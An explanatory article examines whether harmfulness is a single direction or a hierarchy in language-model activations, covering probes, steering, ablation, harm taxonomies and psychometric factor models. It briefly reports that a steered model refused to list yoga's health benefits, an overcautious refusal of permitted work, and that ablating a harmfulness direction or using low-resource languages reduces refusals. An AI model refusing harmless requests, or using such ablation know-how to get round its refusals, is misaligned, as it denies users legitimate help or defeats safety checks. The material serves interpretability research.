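# Is harmfulness one direction in a language model's representations, or a hierarchy of related ones?

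## What it means for harmfulness to be one direction

Language models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen answer most requests but decline some, including requests for help with fraud, violence or spying on a neighbour. The numbers a model computes internally, called activations, differ between harmful and harmless requests before the first word of its answer appears. Researchers often find that one direction in the space of activations separates the two kinds of request well, so they call harmfulness "a direction". They don't yet know how much of harmfulness that direction covers. Forging an invoice and beating someone up are harmful in different ways, and a model could have one general signal for harm, a separate signal for each kind, or something in between.

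### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a request of twenty tokens produces 640 activations. Research on harmfulness mostly takes activations from the residual stream, a running sum that starts as a fixed vector for the token and to which each layer adds its output. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as first adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then adding the output of a small feed-forward network.

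Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a request is the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. The chat format then adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. Researchers usually keep one activation per prompt, from either the last token of the request or one of these format tokens.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers instead of 4,096, and that harmless requests have the average activation (1, 1) and harmful ones (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). A "direction" is a vector of length one like this. To estimate how harmful a new request looks, we multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. For an activation of (3, 2), this sum, called the projection, is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. The harmless average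 projects to 1.4 and the harmful average to 6.4, so the new request is slightly on the harmless side of the midpoint, 3.9.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the same multiplication, after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If violent requests differ from harmless ones by (3, 4) and fraudulent ones by (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A privacy vector of (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with the violence vector. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 away from 0, so a cosine of 0.3 between two kinds of harm is a good deal of overlap, while a value near 0 is expected by chance. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) raise this point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* against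 findings that unrelated concepts are at right angles.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The strong form, that all features are directions, is false because some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that any such claim is well defined only for a stated model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. "Harmfulness is one direction" is therefore shorthand for a more specific claim, such as one about a particular definition of harmfulness in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, on a particular collection of prompts.

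### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the one in the toy example. Run the model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) scale this vector to length one and call a prompt's projection onto it the harmfulness score. The vector reflects everything that differs between the two sets, so if the harmful prompts also happen to be longer or ruder, it reflects length and rudeness too. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) guard against this with matched pairs, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes.

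The other method is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled activations:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p match the labels as closely as possible. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one.

The two methods can give very different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the mean difference a "pattern" and the probe a "filter", terms borrowed from neuroimaging. The pattern is the way activations move when the concept changes. The filter is the direction along which one can read the concept most accurately, and it tilts away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons. Suppose that in the toy model, activations within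 each group have variance 4 in the first number and 1 in the second. The mean difference for violence is still (3, 4), but a least-squares probe divides each entry by its variance, which gives (0.75, 4), 26 degrees away. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a similar problem: when another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap and misses the truth direction.

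In the toy example, the vectors for violence and privacy were at right angles, but the corresponding probes, (0.75, 4) and (1, −3), have a cosine of −0.87. How kinds of harm appear to relate therefore depends partly on whether a study measured the vectors or the probes.

### Testing a direction

A direction that separates prompts may play no part in what the model does next, so researchers also intervene on it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

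x′ = x + α r̂

Ablation removes whatever component an activation has along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In both steering and ablation, r̂ is the direction scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of steering. Steering the toy activation (3, 2) with α = 5 gives (6, 6) and raises its projection onto r̂ from 3.4 to 8.4. Ablating the direction from (3, 2) gives (0.96, −0.72), which has a projection of zero. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer and ablate it at every layer and token position. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

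The choice between pattern and filter also matters for ablation. Fel and colleagues show that removing the mean difference leaves no linear trace of the concept, whereas removing a probe's direction generally leaves some. In the toy model, removing the mean difference makes the harmful and harmless averages coincide, while removing the probe's direction leaves them 2.2 apart, down from 5. So if a new probe still succeeds after an earlier probe's direction is removed, that alone is not evidence that harm occupied a second direction.

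### Readable and used

A probe can easily separate its training examples. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression did so perfectly for all 148 concepts tested, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. Testing on new prompts addresses this problem, but a direction can pass that test even if the model doesn't use it.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that a probe can predict a property accurately from a direction that has little effect on the model's answers. They looked for the direction in Llama-2-7B that represents a named person's year of birth. For each candidate direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted birth year best on the prompts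 used to fit it, with an error of 0.067, compared with 0.25 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. But swapping along the least-squares direction left the predicted decade as wrong as making no change (a squared error of 13.7), while swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. This happens because least squares sets the weight on each principal component of the activations to that component's covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a component that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a slight correlation.

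A direction can also separate harmful from harmless prompts without reliably leading to refusal. Aziz and colleagues gave three models the same harmful prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in well-resourced languages such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Burmese. A harmfulness direction derived from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. (AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance.) Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal in the well-resourced languages, which shows that it affected refusal there. In the low-resource languages, prompts scored lower overall, and the models often did not refuse the harmful ones.

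Recognising that a request is harmful is different from refusing it, and a model can do either without the other. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction leads models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a refusal direction tends to cause refusals without changing whether the model judges the instructions harmful.

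### How researchers divide harm

Testing whether kinds of harm such as violence and fraud share a direction requires a list of those kinds and examples of each. Much of the work on this question uses CatQA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* CatQA has 11 categories with five subcategories each, and ten questions per subcategory, for a total of 550 questions.

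| CatQA category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | theft and robbery; cybercrime; drugs; weapons; trafficking in people |
| Child abuse | neglect; emotional abuse; physical abuse; sexual exploitation; predators online |
| Hate, harassment, violence | terrorism and extremism; bullying online; gender-based violence; hostility to a religion; hostility to a race |
| Malware | ransomware; spyware; adware; trojans; other malicious programs |
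| Physical harm | making weapons; assault; self-harm; dangerous materials; unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | job scams; investment scams; rigging markets; financial fraud; theft of intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | counterfeits; scams; phishing; stolen identities; false advertising |
| Adult content | nude images; adult humour; pornography; explicit dialogue; erotic writing |
| Political campaigning | lobbying; activism; election advertising; partisan comment; misinformation |
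| Privacy violation | doxxing; surveillance; tracking a person's location; stolen data; deepfakes |
| Tailored financial advice | tax; debt; retirement; investment; real estate |

Questions about weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm, and questions about scams appear under both economic harm and fraud. Some pairs of categories will have similar vectors simply because their questions are similar.

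CatQA's harm categories include political campaigning and tailored financial advice because companies restricted them. The categories go back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which compiled them from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Those policies also restricted medical and legal advice, but the paper left both out because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 mostly answered such requests anyway. CatQA's categories therefore partly reflect what chatbots were refusing in 2023. One of its harmful questions is "How can I exploit tax loopholes to minimize taxes on my retirement income?", which a client might routinely ask an accountant.

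The policies have since changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still prohibit political campaigning, but the rule on advice now applies to people who build tools that, without a professional's involvement, give others advice that requires a licence. A companion page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, permits help with drafting a candidate's speech but forbids mass campaign emails.

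Other taxonomies divide harm differently. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, use 14 categories, including animal abuse, and label pairs of a question and an answer. A dangerous question with a safe answer counts as safe, so a direction learned from this dataset reflects the harmfulness of exchanges more than of requests. One pair can carry several labels, and hate speech and discrimination correlate at 0.408. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, which somewhat limits how sharp any "harmfulness" learned from their labels can be. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) groups 314 risks from government rules and company policies under 45, then 16, then 4 broader headings, but this hierarchy is not evidence that a model's representations are hierarchical.

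### Five possible structures

Each kind of harm can be represented by a vector, the mean difference between the model's representations of harmful prompts of that kind and of matched harmless ones. The rival accounts of harmfulness differ in how they relate these vectors, and each can be stated exactly as a factor model from statistics. Two experiments provide evidence about all of these accounts. In the first, researchers train a probe on some kinds of harm and test it on a kind left out. In the second, they remove the shared direction, usually the mean difference over all kinds pooled, and examine what remains of each vector.

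If harmfulness is one direction, the vectors for all categories of harm point the same way and differ at most in length. A probe trained only on violence and fraud works as well on privacy violations as one trained on privacy violations, and removing the shared direction from the vectors leaves only noise. The model may still distinguish fraud from violence, but as topics, using features unrelated to harm.

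**Unrelated directions.** The vectors are at right angles, and a probe for violence does no better than chance on privacy requests. The removal experiment can mislead here, because any set of vectors has an average. The average of eleven unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.30 with each of them and may well classify all eleven kinds of harm tolerably, yet removing it takes away only one eleventh of each vector's squared length. A pooled direction that works on the categories used to compute it is therefore weak evidence of a general harmfulness direction.

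**Correlated directions.** In this case, the directions for different kinds of harm overlap in pairs, but no component is common to all of them. For example, three vectors in a plane could lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.71, and the outer two have a cosine of 0. How well a probe works on a new category of harm then depends on whether its training set included a closely related one. The average of the three vectors points in the same direction as the middle one, so removing that direction reduces the middle vector to zero and leaves the outer two pointing in opposite directions.

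If harmfulness is a tree with intermediate groups, fraud and theft might share a component as harms to property, assault and self-harm might share one as harms to the body, and all four might share a more general one. A probe does best on a new kind of harm when it was trained on another kind from the same group. Suppose the vector for each kind has a squared length of 25, with 9 from the general component, 7 from the group component and 9 from a component specific to that kind. The cosine between the vectors for two kinds is then 0.64 if they are in the same group and 0.36 if they are not. Removing the general component lowers these to 0.44 and 0, so the groups remain visible.

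**A general component plus specific ones.** Each vector is the sum of a part that all kinds share and a part of its own, with no groups in between. If the shared part has length 4 and the specific part length 3, every pair of kinds has a cosine of 0.64. A probe trained on many kinds catches the shared part of a new one and misses the rest. Removal leaves each vector with three fifths of its length, and the remainders are unrelated to each other. (In practice they come out slightly opposed. Remainders after subtracting the direction of an average have to cancel, which for eleven of equal length means a mean cosine of −0.1.)

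Testing a probe on a new category of harm does not distinguish these accounts well. Suppose that, in the last example, activations spread by one unit in every direction around their averages. A probe along the shared part alone then reaches an AUROC of 0.998 on a new kind of harm, compared with 0.9998 for a probe along that kind's own vector. Few test sets are large enough to show this difference, so a researcher could easily mistake a general component with sizeable specific parts for a single direction. The accounts differ much more in what remains after a direction is removed.

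## Factor models with a general factor and specific factors

Factor analysis explains why measurements correlate by supposing that they depend on a few unmeasured variables, called factors. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, and much of the debate about general and specific factors still concerns intelligence tests. The same equations can be applied to measurements of harm. Suppose a researcher trains nine probes, each for one kind of harm, and runs them all on a thousand harmful prompts. This gives a table with a thousand rows (the cases) and nine columns (the variables). If prompts that score high on the fraud probe also tend to score high on the assault probe, those two columns correlate, and the pattern of these correlations can favour one account of harmfulness over another.

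Suppose the nine kinds of harm fall into three groups: property (theft, fraud and counterfeiting), the body (assault, poisoning and self-harm) and privacy (doxxing, surveillance and location tracking).

### Four models and the correlations they imply

Let yⱼ be a prompt's score for harm j, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all the prompts. The one-factor model is

yⱼ = λⱼ g + eⱼ

Here g is the prompt's position on a factor common to all nine kinds of harm, and the loading λⱼ is the weight of that factor in score j. The last term, eⱼ, covers whatever affects only that score, including noise. Its variance, ψⱼ, is the unique variance. The model assumes that the unique terms are uncorrelated with g and with each other, so two scores correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For all nine scores at once,

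Σ = λλᵀ + Ψ

where Σ is the 9 × 9 matrix of variances and covariances that the model implies, λ is the column of nine loadings, and Ψ has the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The correlated-factors model has no g. Each score depends on the factor for its own group k, and the group factors may correlate:

yⱼ = λⱼ fₖ + eⱼ

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ now has a column for each group, with zeros for the scores outside that group, and Φ holds the correlations between the group factors. The higher-order model keeps this equation and adds another to explain why the group factors correlate:

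fₖ = γₖ g + dₖ

Σ = Λ(γγᵀ + Δ)Λᵀ + Ψ

The second-order loading γₖ is the weight of g in group factor k, and dₖ is the rest of that factor. The variance of dₖ, 1 − γₖ², is the kth diagonal entry of Δ. In this model, general harmfulness affects the fraud score only through property harm.

Holzinger and Swineford proposed the bifactor model in 1937. It lets the general factor reach every score directly and gives each group a specific factor s, uncorrelated with g and with the other specific factors:

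yⱼ = aⱼ g + bⱼ sₖ + eⱼ

Σ = aaᵀ + BBᵀ + Ψ

Here a is the column of general loadings, and B holds the specific loadings, with one column per group. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares these four structures and two others on language models' answers to benchmark questions. For nine scores in three groups, the factor models differ as follows.

| Model | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Free parameters |
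|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼ | 18 |
| Correlated factors | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼφₖₗ | 21 |
| Higher-order | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼγₖγₗ | 21 |
| Bifactor | aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ | aᵢaⱼ | 27 |

Nine scores have 45 variances and covariances between them, so the data can contradict any of the four.

If harmfulness is one direction, the one-factor model should fit, with unique variances that are only noise. If the directions are unrelated, their correlations should be near zero and no common factor is needed. If the directions are correlated but have no common component, the correlated-factors model is appropriate. If they form a tree, the appropriate model is either a higher-order model or a bifactor model with the intermediate groups as specific factors.

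The account with a general component and a specific one for each category is harder to test because it requires several scores per category. If each category has only one score, its specific component can't be separated from noise. Both end up in the unique variance, and the bifactor model reduces to a one-factor model. For fraud, a researcher could use one score for each of its five subcategories in CatQA. The model then treats the scores from each category as a group with its own specific factor.

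### A worked example

Suppose the nine scores correlate at 0.7 within a group and at 0.4 between groups. In the bifactor model, only the general factor contributes to correlations between groups, so the product of two general loadings must be 0.4, and each general loading is √0.4, or 0.63. Within a group, the specific factor accounts for the remaining 0.3 of the correlation, so each specific loading is √0.3, or 0.55. Each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from the general factor, 0.3 from the specific factor, and 0.3 is unique to the score.

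Psychologists use two numbers to describe the strength of a general factor. *Explained common variance* is the general factor's share of the variance that the scores have in common. In the example, it is (9 × 0.4)/(9 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.3) = 3.6/6.3, or 57%. *Omega-hierarchical* is the reliability of a total score as a measure of the general factor alone. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, uses both.

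Omega-hierarchical is the share of the variance in the sum of the nine scores that comes from the general factor. The variance of the sum is the total of all 81 entries in the correlation matrix. Nine entries are 1, 18 are 0.7 and 54 are 0.4, so the total is 43.2. The general factor contributes the square of the summed general loadings, (9 × √0.4)² = 32.4, so omega-hierarchical is 32.4/43.2 = 0.75. The specific factors contribute 8.1 to the variance and the unique terms contribute 2.7.

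With ten groups of three instead of three groups of three, and the same loadings, explained common variance stays at 57% but omega-hierarchical rises to 0.91, because adding up many unrelated specific factors dilutes each of them. A pooled harm score can therefore be an excellent measure of general harmfulness even when 43% of the variance the individual scores share comes from specific factors. *Searching for G*, on the structure of a reasoning test, recommends using both numbers to judge whether a test is close enough to having a single factor.

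A higher-order model fits the example equally well. If each score loads √0.7 (0.84) on its group factor and each group factor loads √(4/7) (0.76) on g, scores in the same group correlate at 0.7 and scores in different groups at 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. The correlated-factors model also fits exactly, with correlations of 0.57 between the group factors. With only three groups, these two models usually fit equally well, because three second-order loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. With four groups, four second-order loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the higher-order model can fit worse than the correlated-factors model, and the difference can be tested.

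A one-factor model does not fit. The best-fitting version gives every score a loading of 0.69, so it predicts a correlation of 0.475 for every pair of scores. That is 0.225 too low for pairs within a group and 0.075 too high for pairs from different groups. The model's RMSEA, a common measure of misfit per degree of freedom, is 0.25, and psychologists usually count anything above 0.1 as poor.

With the general factor g held constant, scores in the same group still correlate at 0.5, and scores in different groups correlate at 0. But researchers can't observe g directly. If they instead remove the average of the nine scores, which contains some of each specific factor, the correlations become 0.36 within groups and −0.29 between groups. Removing the average creates this negative correlation artificially, just as it creates artificial opposition among vectors.

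Principal components, which many studies of activations use, have a similar problem. The first principal component of the nine scores has a variance of 4.8, of which only 3.6 comes from the general factor. The next two have a variance of 1.2 each, and the other six 0.3 each. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trains a probe for each subcategory of harm and takes the dominant direction of those probes as the direction for harmfulness. That direction can mix the general factor with specific ones.

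### From a higher-order model to a bifactor model

In 1957 John Schmid and John Leiman published a way to rewrite a higher-order model so that the general factor's effect on each score is visible. Substituting the equation for the group factor into the equation for the score gives

yⱼ = λⱼγₖ g + λⱼ dₖ + eⱼ

which has the form of a bifactor model. In practice the transformation takes four steps, shown here with the numbers from the example:

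1. Fit a model with correlated group factors. Each score has a loading of 0.837 on its group, and the groups correlate at 0.571.
2. Fit a one-factor model to the correlations between the groups. Each group has a loading of √0.571, or 0.756, on g.
3. Multiply each score's group loading by the group's loading on g. This gives the general loading, 0.837 × 0.756 = 0.632.
4. Multiply the same group loading by √(1 − γₖ²), here 0.655, to get the specific loading, 0.837 × 0.655 = 0.548.

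These are the bifactor loadings found earlier, √0.4 and √0.3.

The match requires the ratio of general loading to specific loading to be the same for every score in a group. Steps 3 and 4 ensure this by multiplying every loading in the group by the same two numbers, which makes the ratio γₖ/√(1 − γₖ²), or 1.15 in the example. A general bifactor model allows the ratio to vary within a group. Suppose fraud has a general loading of 0.8 and a specific loading of 0.3, while theft has 0.5 and 0.6. The ratios are 2.67 and 0.83, and no higher-order model with theft and fraud in the same group can produce both. The higher-order model has six fewer free parameters because equal ratios impose two constraints in each of the three groups.

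The proportionality constraint also affects what the specific factors mean. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that if proportionality holds, the specific factors are only the residuals of the group factors. The specific factor for property harm would then be what is left of property harm after removing general harmfulness, so a prompt could score high on property harm but low on its specific factor. Without proportionality, they argue, the meaning of the specific factors becomes unclear.

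Researchers who don't know the groups in advance have to find them from the data, and for a long time Schmid–Leiman was the default way to do so. It works badly when the loadings are not proportional. Jennrich and Bentler (2011) gave an example where it fails to recover a bifactor structure, and proposed rotating the factors directly towards a bifactor pattern instead. According to Qiao, Chen and Ying (2024), in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, rotation rarely produces exact zeros, so a score may have sizeable loadings on two specific factors, and no cut-off for small loadings is certain to fix this. They also say that the later version of the rotation for correlated specific factors fails even when an exact bifactor solution exists, because it cannot hold the correlation between the general and specific factors at zero.

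Qiao, Chen and Ying's method allows each score at most one nonzero specific loading by requiring the product of any two of its specific loadings to be zero. Their algorithm starts with a solution that may violate this rule and increases the penalty for violations until none remain. It chooses the number of groups with BIC, a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

In *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025) extend the approach to trees with any number of layers. Their algorithm starts from the general factor, looks for groups below it, then for subgroups within each group, and stops when no group divides further. They show that a factor needs at least three variables, and at least seven if it has subgroups. Nine kinds of harm can therefore support a general factor with three groups but no further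 layer, while CatQA's 55 subcategories could support more layers.

### Objections from psychometrics

Bifactor models tend to fit well whether or not they are true. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two models on 31 batteries of mental tests taken by 1.7 million people, and the bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of 166 comparisons. But a higher-order model is a bifactor model with extra constraints, so it can never fit the same data more closely. It can score better only on measures that penalise complexity, and it does not always do so even when it is the true model. In a simulation by Morgan and colleagues that Cucina and Byle describe, the true model was higher-order, with four groups of three tests, yet common fit indices were better for the bifactor model 64–72% of the time with 200 cases and 66–83% with 800.

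Cucina and Byle reply that this bias alone would not produce a preference for the bifactor model in nearly every dataset. They also cite Gignac's simulations, in which the bifactor model's advantage grew with the size of the violations of proportionality. This is a good argument that proportionality is false for intelligence tests, but a weaker one for the bifactor model, because many other structures also violate proportionality. Murray and Johnson had made this point with simulated data that followed a higher-order model plus a few small extra links between tests. The bifactor model fitted better because its spare parameters could absorb those links.

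Kan and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets based on an adult intelligence test, using a bifactor model, a higher-order model and a network model in which tests influence one another without any factor. Problems arose when researchers ranked several models using measures meant to judge the overall fit of one. They found no bias in the measures themselves. Results from the network simulations matched what researchers find in real data, but results from the bifactor simulations did not.

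A researcher studying harm could at least check whether the fit depends on the proposed groups. If an arbitrary group such as theft, assault and doxxing worked as well as theft, fraud and counterfeiting, a good fit would be little evidence of how a model organises harm. Hardy and colleagues assigned benchmark questions to benchmarks at random and found that flexible factor models could still fit well. They also found that a bifactor model with correlated specific factors fit best by RMSEA (0.04) but predicted held-out answers much less accurately than the ordinary bifactor model (an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.95).

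Specific factors can also collapse, which means that estimation gives a factor or a unique term a negative variance, which is impossible, or gives the specific factor loadings so small that it effectively disappears. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac treated language models as the cases and 12 tests as the variables. Their higher-order model produced significantly negative residual variances for two of the group factors. Their final model had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance and had an omega-hierarchical of 0.94, and only one weaker group factor, for knowledge and reading or writing. In the harm example, if the specific factor for property harm collapsed, the "general" factor would coincide with whatever theft, fraud and counterfeiting have in common, so calling it general would be misleading.

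The usual remedy is to have enough variables in each group. Cucina and Byle require at least three, and where a group has only two they try four workarounds and report all the results. Three may still not be enough if the specific factors can correlate. The correlations in the worked example also fit a model with general loadings of √0.2, specific loadings of √0.5 and correlations of 0.4 between the specific factors. This model gives correlations of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 within groups and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 between them, but its explained common variance is 29% instead of 57%. Because the loadings in each group are proportional, collecting more cases could not show which solution is right. The 57% depends on the assumption that the specific factors are uncorrelated, which a researcher has to defend on other grounds.

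An older objection is that scores can correlate positively without any common cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose the mind has a large number of small, independent elements, which he later called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because their selections overlap. If one draws on a fraction p of the bonds and the other on a fraction q, they share a fraction pq, and their correlation is pq/√(pq) = √(pq). A one-factor model with loadings √p and √q implies the same correlation.

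The same could happen with harm. Suppose a model has 100 independent features, for things like money, deception, injury and secrecy, and each kind of harm draws on 40 of them with equal weight. If two kinds in the same group share 28 features on average and two in different groups share 16, the average correlations are 28/40 = 0.7 and 16/40 = 0.4, as in the worked example. These correlations don't require any feature to be shared by all nine kinds.

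Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities begin as independent but help one another grow, as a larger vocabulary helps a child with reasoning problems and the reverse. When growth levels off, each ability xᵢ satisfies

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over the other abilities. Weak help is enough. If nine abilities have independent Kᵢ of equal variance and each helps every other with a strength of only 0.074, all of them correlate at 0.4. A factor analysis would find a general factor, but it would be a summary of the outcome, which Kan and colleagues compare to "general health". During training, learning to recognise phishing might similarly help a model recognise identity theft.

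Defenders of general factors can reply that a summary is useful even if it is not a cause. This seems right for predicting which prompts are harmful, but it is less helpful for understanding how a model represents harm. Language models allow tests that are impossible with people, since researchers can alter one feature and see which scores change. If altering one feature by itself changed all nine scores, that would be good evidence of a common component. Ablating a pooled harmfulness direction would not show whether there is one, since even unrelated vectors have an average.

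### Cases and variables in a language model

A factor analysis of harm inside one model could use prompts as cases and the scores of category probes as variables, as in the example at the start. The result then depends on the prompts as well as the model. Suppose there are nine equally common kinds of harm, each with a vector made of a shared part of length 4 and a specific part of length 3, as before. Activations are spread by one unit in every direction, and each probe reads along its own kind's vector. Across harmful prompts, the scores of two probes correlate at 0.45. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts, which score low on every probe, raises the correlation to 0.87, although the vectors have not changed. A large general factor in a mixed set may therefore mostly reflect the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. To learn how kinds of harm relate to each other, it makes more sense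 to fit the factor model to harmful prompts alone.

The vectors themselves can also be the variables in a factor model, since a matrix of cosines has the same algebraic form as a matrix of correlations. In this example, each pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.64. A one-factor model reproduces these cosines with loadings of 0.8 and unique variances of 0.36, where the unique variance is the specific part's share of each vector's squared length. The cases would be the thousands of coordinates in an activation. They are not a sample from a population, so fit indices and significance tests that assume independent cases would not apply, but the loadings would still describe the geometry.

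Many studies use whole models as cases and test scores as variables. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), for instance, finds three factors in eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. Such factors describe how models differ from one another. Suppose every model stored the nine kinds of harm in nine unrelated directions, but companies differed in how much safety training they gave on all nine. Refusal rates for the nine kinds would then correlate across models, producing a general factor that corresponds to nothing in any model's representations.

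Using models as the cases in a factor analysis also causes problems. Many models are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so they are far from independent, as Hardy and colleagues note. A general factor may partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the leading factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A general factor may also reflect how a model tends to answer. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a component that explains 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires, and part of it seems to be how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily experiences. In tests of harm, a general factor could similarly reflect how readily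 a model refuses.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, offer a rare comparison of factors in behaviour with directions in activations. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured how this shifted each copy's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, but the common axis, which made up about half the length of each shift, seems to reflect fine-tuning itself rather than a general factor among the traits. With that axis removed, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activations than random pairs. Of six factors from an earlier analysis of the models' behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Most of the traits concerned personality, so the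 result may not carry over to kinds of harm, but it is a good reason not to infer the structure of activations from the structure of behaviour.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a different factor model to activations, treating the numbers in an activation as variables and tokens as cases. They divided the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions and fitted ten factors within each, using 100 million activations per fit. Their model has no general factor and no groups of variables, so the factors within a region can be rotated freely. If W holds the loadings and Q is any rotation, WQ implies the same covariances as W, so the data determine the ten-dimensional subspace but not the individual factors. In a bifactor model, the zeros in the loading matrix prevent this free rotation.

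*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the kind of correlation table a bifactor model needs. It uses probes on activations to predict 272 people's scores on 16 questionnaire subscales, with each person's answers to the questionnaire being predicted left out of the prompt. It then computes the 16 × 16 matrix of correlations between the predicted scores. Researchers could repeat this procedure with probes for kinds of harm, and prompts in place of people, and fit all four models to the resulting matrix.

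As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a bifactor model to a language model's activations, for harm or anything else. In the closest test, Park and colleagues subtract the general harmfulness component from each category's vector and steer with the remainder. This can show whether the category-specific parts affect behaviour, but it does not estimate loadings or separate a category's specific part from noise.

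## What a hierarchy of concepts predicts about vectors

Assault is a kind of violence, and violence is a kind of harm. If a language model represents all three as vectors, this nesting may restrict the angles between them. Kiho Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proved one such restriction in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The vector for a broad concept should be at right angles to the difference between that vector and a narrower concept's vector. Research on this prediction mostly concerns everyday concepts such as animals and places, so applying it to harm takes some care.

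### The orthogonality theorem

The theorem is about the last step of a model's computation. After the final layer, the model has a vector λ for the text so far, and each token y in its vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The probability that y comes next is

P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Park and colleagues identify a concept such as "animal" with the set of tokens that have that attribute. One concept is narrower than another if its tokens are a subset of the other's, as the tokens for mammals are a subset of those for animals.

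A vector represents "animal" if adding it to λ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else, including the odds of a mammal against a bird. Adding a vector v changes the log odds of one token against another by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), so all animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", must have the same projection onto the animal vector. Words for other things share a different projection, which we can make zero by choosing a suitable origin. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that its squared length equals the projection of an animal word.

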